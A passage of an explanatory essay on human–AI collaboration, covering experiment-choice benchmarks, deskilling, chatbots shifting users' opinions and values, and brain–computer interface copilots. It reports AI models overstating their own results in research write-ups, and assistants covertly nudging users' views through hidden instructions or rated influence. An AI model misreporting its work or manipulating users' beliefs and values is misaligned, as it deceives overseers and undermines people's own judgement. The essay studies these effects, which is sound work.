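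Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared people and a model directly in *TasteVal*, which tests how well someone chooses experiments in eight open-ended AI research tasks. The person or model designs the experiments and draws the conclusions, while the same coding agent runs every experiment, so programming skill gives no advantage. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing budget 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 experts. Models' efficiency on the test has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

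*TasteVal* covers forming hypotheses and judging results, which Licklider expected to leave to people, at least at first. It does not test human–computer teams, so an expert working with Opus 5.5 might do better or worse than the model alone. The evidence from chess and the hotel reviews suggests that a team becomes more likely to do worse as the model's lead over the person grows.

Models have done much worse at coming up with something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence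 of invention. In an earlier study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both papers.

These findings may differ because it is easier to choose the next experiment well when someone has already posed a manageable problem, as people had in *TasteVal*. Epoch AI's models had to search a much larger set of possible methods, most of them useless. The two studies also picked their human competitors differently, since *TasteVal* recruited experts and set them tasks, whereas Epoch AI chose a method because it had succeeded. Many other researchers had presumably looked for a better training method over the same period and failed, and a typical one might have done no better than the models. Epoch AI's study does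 show that people were still supplying inventions that those models could not, as Hanson's account of scattered discoveries would predict, but it doesn't show that any particular researcher was indispensable.

### Taking the tool away

So far the person working alone has been a fixed baseline, but using a tool can change what someone can do without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to point out adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the AI in the three months after.

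The doctors may have come to rely on the machine to notice things for them. But the study compared two periods and was not randomised, so the patients or the workload may also have changed. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, also below the original rate. Either the AI did not make up for the skill they had lost, or something other than skill had changed.

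If the loss of skill was real, it would distort the removal test, because a machine can look more valuable as its users lose skill. In the later period, the doctors' detection rate was about three points higher with AI than without it. But even with AI, their rate was about three points lower than it had been in the earlier period.

A randomised experiment in Turkish schools gives stronger evidence of a similar effect, though on learning a skill rather than keeping one. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues let nearly a thousand pupils practise mathematics with or without GPT-4. Pupils with an ordinary chat version did 48% better on the practice problems than those without GPT-4, but 17% worse in an exam where nobody could use it. A second version gave hints that teachers had helped to design, instead of just giving answers. Pupils with this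 version did 127% better in practice and about as well in the exam as those who had practised without GPT-4. The harm therefore depended on how the work was divided between the pupil and the machine.

### A person who adds nothing to the score

In all these experiments, someone outside the team had already decided what counted as success. The chess teams had to win, the doctors had to find the right disease, and the pupils had to solve the problems. The scores therefore could not reflect what either partner might contribute by choosing the goal.

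*Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (Zhang, Wang and Yi, 2025) reviews 134 papers on people and AI making things together, and distinguishes agency from control. Agency means intentionally starting an action and directing it towards a goal, while control is the practical means of carrying it out. The usual removal test takes away someone's control after the goal is in place. The engineers who wanted a better stent had no control left once GPT-6 Astra started work, so removing them then would have changed nothing, but removing them a week earlier would have left the model with no objective.

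A person can even lower the team's score and still get what she wants. Suppose a woman playing chess with her young son asks an engine for moves that will lose narrowly after a long, exciting game. The team scores worse than the engine would alone, but she is using the engine's skill to create the game she wants, which few players could arrange as well without it.

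## Does the machine change what the person wants?

The mother in that chess game is the source of the result only if the wish for a long, exciting game was her own. Suppose she got the idea from the chess program, whose makers had noticed that families who play long games keep paying for it. She would still be setting the goal, and the engine would have none without her, but that goal would have come partly from the program.

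### The only one steering

*Cyborgism* (Kees and Janus, 2023) proposed a way of working with language models that would rule this out. Kees and Janus wanted to speed up AI safety research without building AI agents that pursue their own goals, so they chose base models, which are trained only to predict how a text continues and lack the further training that turns them into assistants. Such a model, they argued, contains a great deal of knowledge but has no preferences about where the text should go. In their "cyborg", human and machine thinking mix, but only human preferences coordinate the thinking, so "the human is the only one steering".

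Janus writes little by hand and steers mostly by selecting text in Loom, a program that displays a text as a branching tree. The model writes several continuations, Janus picks one, and the model carries on from there, usually for no more than a paragraph before the next choice. Janus usually looks at fewer than five candidates but sometimes at a hundred, so a choice typically supplies about two bits of information and occasionally six or seven.

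The candidates still come from the model. If they all lean the same way, Janus has to ask for more or write something different by hand. One reader commented that some of the steering therefore happens inside the model, and that the claim about the human is false unless it is qualified. Kees and Janus's definition also leaves out most of the AI that people use today, so someone who thinks with an ordinary chatbot isn't a cyborg by their standard. They thought that training a model to be an assistant makes it more goal-directed, and that its preferences and biases then filter everything it writes.

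Another commenter thought the most fundamental objection was that nobody knows how to tell whether a person still controls the cyborg they are part of. Nicholas Kees Dupuis, who signed the essay as Nicholas Kees, agreed that this was important but asked whether it was any worse for cyborgs than for other systems with a human in the loop. He said the project needed an answer because its whole point was to keep the human fully in control. *Cyborgism* doesn't give one. It lists formalising intuitions about agency as future work and warns that researchers might build systems in which the human is not the source of agency. A third commenter expected a failure to look less like a power struggle and more like new goals that neither the human nor the machine had before.

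Asking the person may not settle whether the machine has changed what they want. One commenter reported feeling more like themselves when thinking with a language model, but a person could feel that way whether they were in full control or their goals had drifted.

### Three ways to change a decision

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) gives the example of a woman who is offered a better-paid job in another city, but whose partner would rather stay. If she asks a chatbot what to consider, it could change her decision by narrowing her options, supplying her reasons, or altering her preferences.

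If the machine presents only accepting or refusing as options, she may never think of asking to work remotely. She wants what she always wanted, but she is choosing from a shorter list. Someone could test whether this determined her choice by showing her the missing option. If she takes it immediately, for reasons she already had, then leaving it out had changed her decision.

The chatbot might instead tell her, wrongly, that her industry is dying out in her city, which would give her a reason to move. If her decision to move depends on that claim, correcting the error should reverse the decision.

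Or the chatbot might present every option and get every fact right, but dwell on her career until she cares more about advancement than she did before. Neither a new option nor a correction would then change her mind. To detect this change, we can check whether she ranks the same outcomes differently than before when given the same facts, preferably on a question that she and the chatbot never discussed.

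A person who is missing an option or believes a false reason may make a decision that scores badly on her own ranking of the outcomes. If a chatbot has changed that ranking, her decision can score perfectly on the new one.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest received suggestions from an assistant, the language model GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. People with an assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue for its side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the pro-social-media assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

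On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion from the assistant. Few noticed the bias. Even among those whose own view the assistant contradicted, only 30% recognised that its suggestions were unbalanced.

A larger follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, tested 2,582 people in two experiments on topics including the death penalty and whether felons should vote. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people's attitudes moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale, even among those who accepted none of its suggestions. The same suggestions had less effect when shown as fixed text. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*,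 this surprised the lead author, Sterling Williams-Ceci, because similar warnings can protect people against misinformation.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) investigated how this happens. They interviewed 19 people who had just written with an opinionated assistant, showing them a replay of the session, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Writers began to ask whether they agreed with the latest suggestion instead of what they thought about the subject. One said they would never have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the assistant. Another disliked its cheerful view of social media and wrote rebuttals, but these were still about topics the assistant had raised. The suggested topics also appeared in the text people wrote themselves. The writers felt in control because they could delete anything, but, as Bhat and colleagues put it, they "could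 not choose which AI ideas they saw".

This looks like an effect of narrowing people's options, since they saw the assistant's ideas before they had finished thinking of their own. But the suggestions also contained reasons, such as the claim that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment, and these may have persuaded people. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could show writers the topics that the assistant had crowded out and see whether their opinions moved back.

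### Adopting the machine's answer

*Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people puzzles adapted from a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In a well-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which had secret instructions to give either the right answer or a wrong one.

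People with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even when they had made mistakes. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), rewards and immediate feedback made them much more likely to overrule wrong answers but didn't eliminate the effect. People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its answers uncritically.

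An AI can change a person's judgement by giving an answer, even without an argument for it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of twelve faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their own answer about a third of the time when the AI's was different, and almost never when it was the same.

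Following the chatbot can be sensible. If people relied on it equally whatever its record, the 25-point gain when it is right and the 15-point loss when it is wrong imply that access to it would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time. Wharton Executive Education also notes that deferring may be entirely rational on well-defined tasks where the AI is more accurate.

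These participants presumably wanted the right answer throughout and would have dropped the wrong one if somebody had explained the mistake. The chatbot changed their beliefs, so this case belongs with supplying reasons. Surrender affects goals more directly when the question has no established answer to check against, as when the woman with the job offer asks what she ought to care about.

### Values that shift and shift back

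Rahman and colleagues tested this more directly. They asked 200 Americans to write advice on three real dilemmas and complete a questionnaire about their own values after each one. For the second dilemma, 150 of them first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The chatbots had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 read a fixed set of considerations compiled from the same three models.

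Compared with the readers, people who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests and less to social ones. The shift was between 0.37 and 0.51 of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people ordinarily differ. It happened mainly because they rated their own success and status as more important, rather than because they cared less about others. All three chatbots moved people in the same direction, and people's opinion of the chatbot didn't predict how far they moved. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had disappeared.

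Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether preferences changed, because its questionnaire was about what mattered to people, not what they thought about the dilemma. But the conversations took almost four minutes longer than the reading, so the extra time may explain some of the effect. The questionnaire may also have measured which values were on people's minds, not which they held more deeply.

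A short-lived shift can still matter if someone makes a lasting decision during it. The woman could accept the job while advancement seems unusually important to her, and still be living in another city long after the feeling has passed. The effects of deliberate influence may also last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgments changed them for two weeks after five-minute chats.

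### Real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for similar influence outside the laboratory, in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Sharma and McCain, two of the paper's four authors, listed Anthropic as their affiliation. The paper counts a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. In the paper's example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature, or draft a public comment that doesn't express her view.

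Transcripts rarely show what people value or what they do next, so the researchers used software to rate each conversation's potential for such distortions. The most common severe risk was of distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health. Some people repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest, received exact wording and instructions on how many hours to wait, and appeared to send the messages almost unchanged. Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

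Conversations with moderate or severe potential for this kind of influence received a thumbs-up more often than average. If developers train models on such ratings, they could select for this influence without intending to. Among rated conversations, the share with this potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the people giving ratings may have changed too.

Sharma and colleagues don't treat all dependence as disempowering. Someone who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill, but she may still see the world accurately and act on her values. Deferring to someone else can be harmless for the same reason. However, their definition of disempowerment requires some way to tell which values are a person's own.

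### Friends, books and advertising

People's wants have always come partly from outside influences. The woman may care about her career because her father did, or because of a novel she read at fifteen, and advertising has probably influenced the kind of flat she hopes to afford. If goals with outside origins didn't count as a person's own, nobody would be the source of any optimisation. Influence can also be good for people. Rahman and colleagues mention evidence that long conversations with AI can durably weaken belief in conspiracy theories.

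Unlike a book, a chatbot responds, and in the follow-up experiments, interactive suggestions influenced people more than fixed text did. A chatbot also reaches more people than a friend does, so the same model may push millions in the same direction. Mor Naaman, the follow-up's senior author, told Science News that changing 20,000 votes in Pennsylvania could flip an election. But advertising reaches millions too, and scale makes an influence more important without making it illegitimate.

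A more promising criterion is whether a person endorses the new want on reflection, once she knows how she came by it. But she has to reflect with the values she now has. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote a paragraph giving their opinion and then edited an AI-generated version. They preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph. They could sincerely have said this either because the AI version put their opinion into better words or because reading it had changed their opinion.

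Regret is better evidence than approval, because someone who says "it wasn't me" is rejecting the influence despite having been under it. But recognising an influence may not be enough to escape it. *When the Loop Closes* (Cheng and Song, 2026) describes how Cheng built a system of chatbot instructions for managing his own thinking and within two days was handing decisions over to it. He accurately described what was happening but continued until somebody interrupted him. Cheng has bipolar disorder and had gone without sleep to finish the system, and the paper can't rule out an episode of illness. This single case illustrates a possibility but doesn't show how often it happens.

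One precaution is to record what you think before consulting the machine, as Naaman does. You can then see whether your opinion changed, but not whether it changed for the worse. If you always went back to your earlier opinion, you would also undo changes for the better, such as learning to love opera.

Whether an influence can be reversed also doesn't tell us whether it is bad. The shift that Rahman and colleagues found wore off within one task, while learning to read changes a person permanently and few people would object to it. Being able to undo an influence does limit the damage if the influence turns out to be bad.

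Another criterion is whether the influence serves someone else's aim. One way to test this is to ask what would retarget the influence, or direct it towards a different outcome. Jakesch and colleagues could make people's posts and opinions lean the other way by changing a hidden instruction, so to that extent the experimenters controlled the goal. A friend who recommends the job for the woman's sake would change the advice if her circumstances changed, while a recruiter on commission might change it if the commission changed. The smart glasses' sponsored wine suggestion serves the sponsor's aim, because a payment from another producer would have changed it.

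But the criterion misses unintended influence. Rahman and colleagues had told their chatbots not to promote any values, and no one seems to have chosen the direction in which people moved. The woman could likewise end up with different priorities that served nobody's aim.

*Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) proposes that the AI should make its intentions and limits visible, adapt its help as the user's abilities grow, and let her endorse, contest or override what it does. These conditions respond to philosophical accounts of manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, tricks her, pressures her or stays hidden. The writing experiments suggest that visibility and a right to override offer less protection than they seem to. Warnings made the bias visible but did not reduce its effect, and being able to delete any suggestion made writers comfortable accepting more of them. It might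 help more to show people what the assistant would have suggested under the opposite instruction, which would also restore some of the missing options.

### Who can dismiss the machine?

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) classifies AI agents by who can withdraw their authority, not by where their goals came from. A mandate is an authorisation to act on someone's behalf, which that person can revoke. An agent is autonomous if it has no mandate. A program that learns a game by playing against itself is an example, even if people gave it the goal of winning. Delegated agency means acting under a mandate, as when a developer gives a coding agent a task. Symbiotic agency is delegated agency in which the mandate continues over time. The agent stays connected to the person's situation, estimates her condition and adapts to her within limits she has authorised.

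If the woman asks a chatbot to draft a letter accepting the job, she is delegating. A symbiotic assistant might read her messages all day, infer that she is unhappy at work, and decide when to remind her about the offer. It would have far more opportunity to influence her than the chatbot does, because it would also choose when to bring up the job. Ferreira relies on the mandate to keep such an assistant answerable to the woman. The framework is purely theoretical. The right to revoke the mandate also protects her only if she would still think of using it.

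Ferreira also distinguishes the person who holds the mandate from the owner, who keeps the agent running and can shut it down. The woman may be free to dismiss her assistant at any time, but the company that runs it can affect whether she ever wants to by changing how it talks to her.

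## What changes when the computer is wired to the brain?

Someone who dislikes a chatbot's advice can type something else, and the reading and typing give her time to notice that she dislikes it. A brain–computer interface removes some of those steps because it can respond to her brain activity before she has moved or spoken. How far the result is hers therefore depends on what happens to the signal on its way to the device.

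### From neurons to a moving cursor

Neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses. In the part of the brain that controls movement, a neuron typically fires faster when a person tries to move in one particular direction, even if an injury stops the signal from reaching the muscles. Electrodes inside the brain can pick up the pulses of individual neurons. Electrodes on the scalp (EEG) need no surgery but record only the blurred activity of very many neurons at once. Ian Burkhart, who was paralysed from the chest down in a diving accident, had an implant with 96 electrodes in his brain for seven and a half years, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

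A decoder is a program that turns such recordings into commands. One of the simplest kinds multiplies the activity at each electrode by a weight and adds up the results:

rightward speed = w<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>r<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>96</sub>r<sub>96</sub>

Here r is how far the firing rate at an electrode is above its usual level, and w is the weight for that electrode. To find the weights, researchers ask the user to attempt a series of known movements, then calculate which weights would have predicted those movements best. An electrode gets a positive weight if it records the most firing when she tries to move right, and a negative weight if it does so when she tries to move left.

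The command moves a cursor or a robotic arm, and the user watches what happens. If the cursor drifts too low, she tries to push it up, which changes the activity in her brain and therefore the next command. Because of this feedback, people can often control the device well enough even when the decoder makes frequent small errors.

The user and the decoder also learn from each other. *Continuous Three-Dimensional Control of a Virtual Helicopter* noted in 2011 that many brain-computer interfaces adapt to their users while the users adapt to them. Its participants flew a simulated helicopter by imagining movements, after practising on a cursor that moved in only one dimension. A decoder can also learn from involuntary reactions. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes an experiment in which Liu and colleagues improved a decoder's accuracy by about 20% using error potentials,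 the brain's electrical response to noticing a mistake. The experiment involved ten participants and six hours of use.

After enough of this, the skill belongs to the user and the decoder jointly. The user has learned to produce patterns that suit the decoder's weights, and those weights would be nearly useless with another person's brain. But the goals are still easy to assign. The decoder's task is to work out what the user is trying to do, so her intention is the standard for judging its output.

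### Where the machine begins to choose

In *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (2025), Zou, Gamez and colleagues describe a system that left nearly all the control with the user. A person with paralysis in all four limbs drove a car remotely through an obstacle course, moving a cursor to set the speed and steering. The final version added a click for emergency braking, and with it the participant did as well as people without paralysis at driving through a simulated town with traffic.

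Other systems add a copilot, a program that estimates where the user wants to go and helps her get there. A common way to do this is to blend two commands:

movement = (1 − α) × user's command + α × copilot's command

The copilot does nothing when α is 0 and makes every movement itself when α is 1. Even at 1, it might still be serving her if it works out the destination from her signals. A large α therefore shows that the machine does most of the selecting, but not that it has taken over choosing the goal.

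In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), Lee, Kao and colleagues tested two copilots with people wearing EEG caps. One of the four participants was paralysed from the waist down, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025).

The researchers first had to deal with the fact that EEG also picks up eye movements, so a decoder could learn where people were looking instead of what they were trying to do. Participants made or attempted movements, such as moving the left leg, when the words appeared on a screen. The words "Left Leg" could appear at any of eight positions around the screen, and the cursor moved towards them if the decoder detected the correct action. The direction of a person's gaze therefore did not indicate which action was correct. When the researchers later tried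 to recover the position of the words from the decoder's internal activity, they did no better than chance.

In one task, participants had to move a cursor to one of eight targets and hold it there for half a second. The copilot was a program trained by reinforcement learning. With its help, the paralysed participant hit targets at 3.9 times the previous rate, according to *Brain-AI System Translates Thoughts Into Movement*.

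In another task, participants steered a robotic arm over a table with four blocks and four crosses, and had to put a particular block on a particular cross. A camera located the blocks and crosses for the copilot. When the hand came within 2.54 centimetres of a block, the arm picked it up automatically, and put it down in the same way at a cross. Without the copilot, participants had to grasp and release the blocks themselves by hovering.

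| Participant | Successes without the copilot | Successes with the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed participant | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Participant H1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Participant H2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Participant H4 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

Lee and colleagues didn't test the copilot alone, but it had no way to know which block to move or where to put it. If it had chosen both at random and never fumbled, it would have succeeded once in sixteen attempts, or about twice in 32. The paralysed participant succeeded zero times alone and ten times with the copilot, so each contributed something the other lacked.

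The participant supplied four bits per trial, two to choose the block and two to choose the cross, and the machine controlled the grasp. It seems natural to say that the participant moved the block. Ordinary reaching is much the same, since nobody consciously controls each muscle. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, gives the example that a skilled person solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions a second about which face to turn. Practised movement routines, the spinal cord and the feel of the cube guide the rest of the movement.

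The comparison fails when the copilot chooses the block. In early trials of a longer task, the arm would pick up a block only if that block also scored highest on a formula combining its distance with the direction the user was steering. Once, this made the arm pick up the wrong block. Twice, the arm failed to put a block down on a cross that the hand had already reached. In these three cases, the formula overrode what the participant was trying to do. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that the copilot helps "without taking control away from the user", which is a fair description of most of the trials.

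The study was also very small, and Lee and colleagues selected people whose brain signals were usable. They tested two other people with paraplegia for a day but did not continue with them, because their EEG barely changed when they tried to move their legs.

### Who wrote the sentence?

Speech implants give the machine more to choose from. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues reported on a man who could no longer speak intelligibly because of ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. He had 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. As he tried to talk, a decoder estimated which speech sounds he was attempting, and language models then picked the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000. About 97% of the words were correct.

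Such a system weighs what the signals suggest against what people usually say:

P(words | signals) ∝ P(signals | words) × P(words)

Suppose the man wants to joke that his soup is bold. His brain signals fit "bold" twice as well as "cold", but the language model gives "cold" fifty times the probability of "bold" after "the soup is". The combined odds favour "cold" by 25 to 1, so the screen shows "the soup is cold". His brain signals supplied one bit of evidence for "bold", while the language model supplied 5.6 bits for "cold".

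If he had meant "cold", the same sentence would have appeared, and most people would readily call it his. This suggests testing authorship by asking whether the sentence would have been different if he had meant something else. It would have been if the signals were clear, but when they are weak and the language model strongly favours the usual remark, he gets that remark whatever he means. He would then be the author of his ordinary sentences only by coincidence, and would lose the unusual ones. An average accuracy of 97% could hide this, because most of what anyone says is fairly predictable.

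According to Jiang, a decoded state becomes a person's expression only when that person selects, recognises and authorises it. The brain activates many words that a person never says, such as words they read silently, imagine, hold back or choose between. Jiang argues that as decoders get better at detecting such words, the user's confirmation matters more, because it determines which of them become speech.

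Confirmation is a weaker safeguard if disagreeing is slow. Someone who needs half a minute to correct a sentence while his friends wait may accept "cold" and give up the joke. The experiments on writing assistants found that people's opinions could shift even though they were free to delete every suggestion.

Some systems leave even more of the sentence to the machine. In *A Conversational Brain-Artificial Intelligence Interface*, Meunier, Žák and colleagues (2024) propose that the user supply only a high-level intention while an AI works out the details. They hope this will help people with cognitive impairments, whom ordinary interfaces often exclude. If such a system offered eight replies to a question, the user's choice among them would supply three bits of information. A sixty-character sentence contains roughly sixty bits, because each letter of English adds about one bit given the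 text before it. The user would have decided what to answer, but he would deserve little credit for the wording.

### When a device feels like part of the self

For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2019), the philosopher Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six people with epilepsy who had tested an implant that warned them of seizures. The implant recorded brain activity, and a program estimated the risk of a seizure and displayed it on a handheld unit. One woman said she and the device had become one. It had made her more confident, since she could prepare for a seizure or stop worrying about one. When the company behind the device ran out of money, she had to have it removed, and she felt she had lost part of herself. The interviews also revealed that the device could cause distress and a feeling of having lost control.

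This implant gave the woman warnings, and she decided what to do. It never moved anything or chose a word for her. If she felt united with a device that left nearly all the acting to her, then the feeling of unity is a poor guide to which part of a system does the selecting. The feeling fits better with what Clark and Chalmers said about Otto's notebook, since the warnings were always available and she trusted them.

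Nobody knows how common such experiences are. Even if exactly one of the six had felt this way, the true proportion among similar patients could be from under 1% to 64%, with 95% confidence. Gilbert himself has warned against exaggeration. He and two other colleagues reviewed more than 1,500 articles on deep brain stimulation, which treats conditions such as Parkinson's disease by sending current into the brain. They found many claims that it changes people's personality or sense of self, but very few studies that had collected evidence from patients. They concluded that much of the debate rested on speculation.

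A shortage of studies doesn't show that the changes are rare, because researchers may not have asked about them. Generalising from one device to another is also risky. Deep brain stimulation directly alters brain activity, whereas the seizure implant only recorded it, so if both affect a person's sense of self, they probably do so in different ways.

Losing a device can be serious whether or not it felt like part of the self. Tu's list of harms reported in trials includes the loss of functions that people may depend on. In November 2026, the BCI Pioneers Coalition, a group of trial participants co-founded by Burkhart, published *OUR BCI*, its own recommendations on consent, privacy and care after a trial ends. According to Newsroom America, the group wants researchers to keep devices working for a reasonable period after a trial and participants to have access to their own brain data.

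### What the devices can do in 2026

The "invasive" system that China approved on 13 March 2026 is a coin-sized device that sits in the skull, with electrodes on the dura, the tough outer layer of tissue around the brain, rather than in the brain itself (Isaacs-Thomas, 2026, *ICYMI*). It is for people aged 18 to 60 who have partial paralysis from a neck injury. China's health insurance authority gave it a billing code within 48 hours, according to Platt (2026), in *Government Strategy Is Shaping the Global Brain-Computer Interface Race*.

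No brain-computer implant was on the US market in September 2026. Staff of the congressional commission NSCEB wrote in *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) that many implants fail after the first year, often because the signal deteriorates or the battery wears out. Several companies besides Neuralink are running trials, including Precision Neuroscience, Paradromics and Synchron, and one aim is to restore communication to people who can't speak (Bettelheim and Owens, *Future of Health Care*, 2026). Alexander reports in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* that an implant from the German company CorTec has both stimulated a stroke patient's brain as therapy and let the patient control a computer.

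All these devices are for patients. *Governing Augmentative Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 report by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, covers devices for healthy people. It found that no commercially available interface had reliably taken anyone beyond normal human ability in real-world conditions, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Rules for Brain Augmentation Arrived Before the Augmentation* (2026). Experts consulted for the report expected the first real enhancement to be in controlling external devices, followed by speech decoding without surgery. They thought that improving cognition would require a much better understanding of the brain. The report gives no dates for these advances.

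Healthy people already wear simpler devices, though not always for their own purposes. Nexithon Technologies notes that some organisations are testing headsets that monitor fatigue in aviation and mining. A pilot might welcome a warning that she is falling asleep. But if her employer receives the signal, it may also use the data to decide whom to promote, and she may not feel free to refuse the headset. From January 2027, California will ban employers from using AI tools to collect workers' neural data, with exceptions for safety and for some defence and aerospace work.

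### Merging to keep up

Elon Musk, who co-founded Neuralink, has argued for years that people will have to merge with AI if they don't want it to leave them behind. In his view, anyone with a smartphone is already partly merged with a machine, but the connection is far too slow, because people have to push their thoughts out through their fingers. An implant would remove that bottleneck. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in a 2017 essay, *The Merge*, that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, and that merging is probably the best outcome people can hope for. Altman later co-founded Merge Labs to develop brain–computer interfaces. OpenAI is among its funders, and Centre for Future Generations' *Wired for the future* gives its expected valuation as 850 million dollars. (The philosopher Susan Schneider objects that a person might not survive the merger, which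 is a separate problem.)

Musk's argument assumes that people have much more to say than their fingers can type. Jiang calls this the "BCI I/O myth" and tests it against a survey by Zheng and Meister, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They estimated how quickly people reduce the uncertainty about what they will do in a task. A fast typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. At about one bit per character, she produces ten bits a second. How hard she presses the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. Across tasks including typing, moving, perceiving and remembering, the rate was typically around ten bits a second.

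An implant with 1,024 electrodes, each measured 20,000 times a second at ten bits a measurement, would collect about 200 million bits a second. Most of these bits describe noise, or activity that makes no difference to what the person does. Jiang distinguishes between how much an interface can record, how many brain states a decoder can tell apart, and what a person can choose and confirm. More electrodes help with recording and decoding. But if a person forms new intentions at ten bits a second, even a perfect implant would transmit them only about as fast as a telephone call, a comparison Zheng and Meister make half in jest.

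Reaching that speed would be an enormous gain for someone who can't speak or type, but Musk's proposal is about healthy people, who can already make the telephone call.

The estimate does not settle the matter, because Zheng and Meister measured people who were using their bodies. The brain might produce a faster stream of plans that never reaches the muscles. Jiang accepts that this is an open question but gives a reason for doubt. Mammal brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution, while their main rhythms hardly changed. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that this may be because muscles work at much the same speed in a mouse as in a whale, and a brain has to keep time with the body it controls. If he is right, the brain may not have a much faster stream of intentions to transmit, though only a better interface could test this directly.

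Sending abilities into the brain has its own difficulties. Jiang points out that a pianist's skill depends on her hands, her hearing and years of correcting mistakes, so a pattern of activity copied from her brain would not fit another person's fingers. Stimulation might speed up practice but probably couldn't replace it. Jiang leaves open whether purely factual knowledge would be easier to transfer.

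How much the limit matters depends on what the person has to do. At ten bits a second, she can express 288,000 bits in an eight-hour day, which is plenty for telling a machine what she wants but not for checking all its work. Suppose an AI makes a thousand choices a second, each among sixteen options. That is 4,000 bits a second, so she could make at most one choice in 400 herself. If an implant somehow made her ten times as fast, she could make one in forty. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem on control implies that her observations couldn't remove more uncertainty than the link carried. She could still set the machine's aim and stop it, as she already can with a keyboard.

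A faster link also doesn't determine which side is in control. Altman thought the merge had already begun, and his examples were that phones tell people what to do and social media feeds determine how they feel. If these count as merging, someone could merge completely with an AI and have no influence over what the pair did.

Jiang describes a high-bandwidth brain interface as a probe that could detect what a person is paying attention to, how tired she is, or an emotion she has not reported. A copilot could use these signals to help her better, as the engineer's program did when it had her own ordering of the brackets. A company could use the same signals to learn which suggestions she accepts when she is tired. If the implant could also stimulate her brain, as CorTec's can, the company might be able to influence what she wants without persuading her.

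Whoever trains the copilot and sets α therefore has more influence over the direction than the user would gain from a thousand extra electrodes. She would need to be able to change those settings, switch the device off, and keep it. The woman with the seizure implant wanted to keep hers but lost it because its maker ran out of money.

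## Would an enhanced or uploaded person be the same person?

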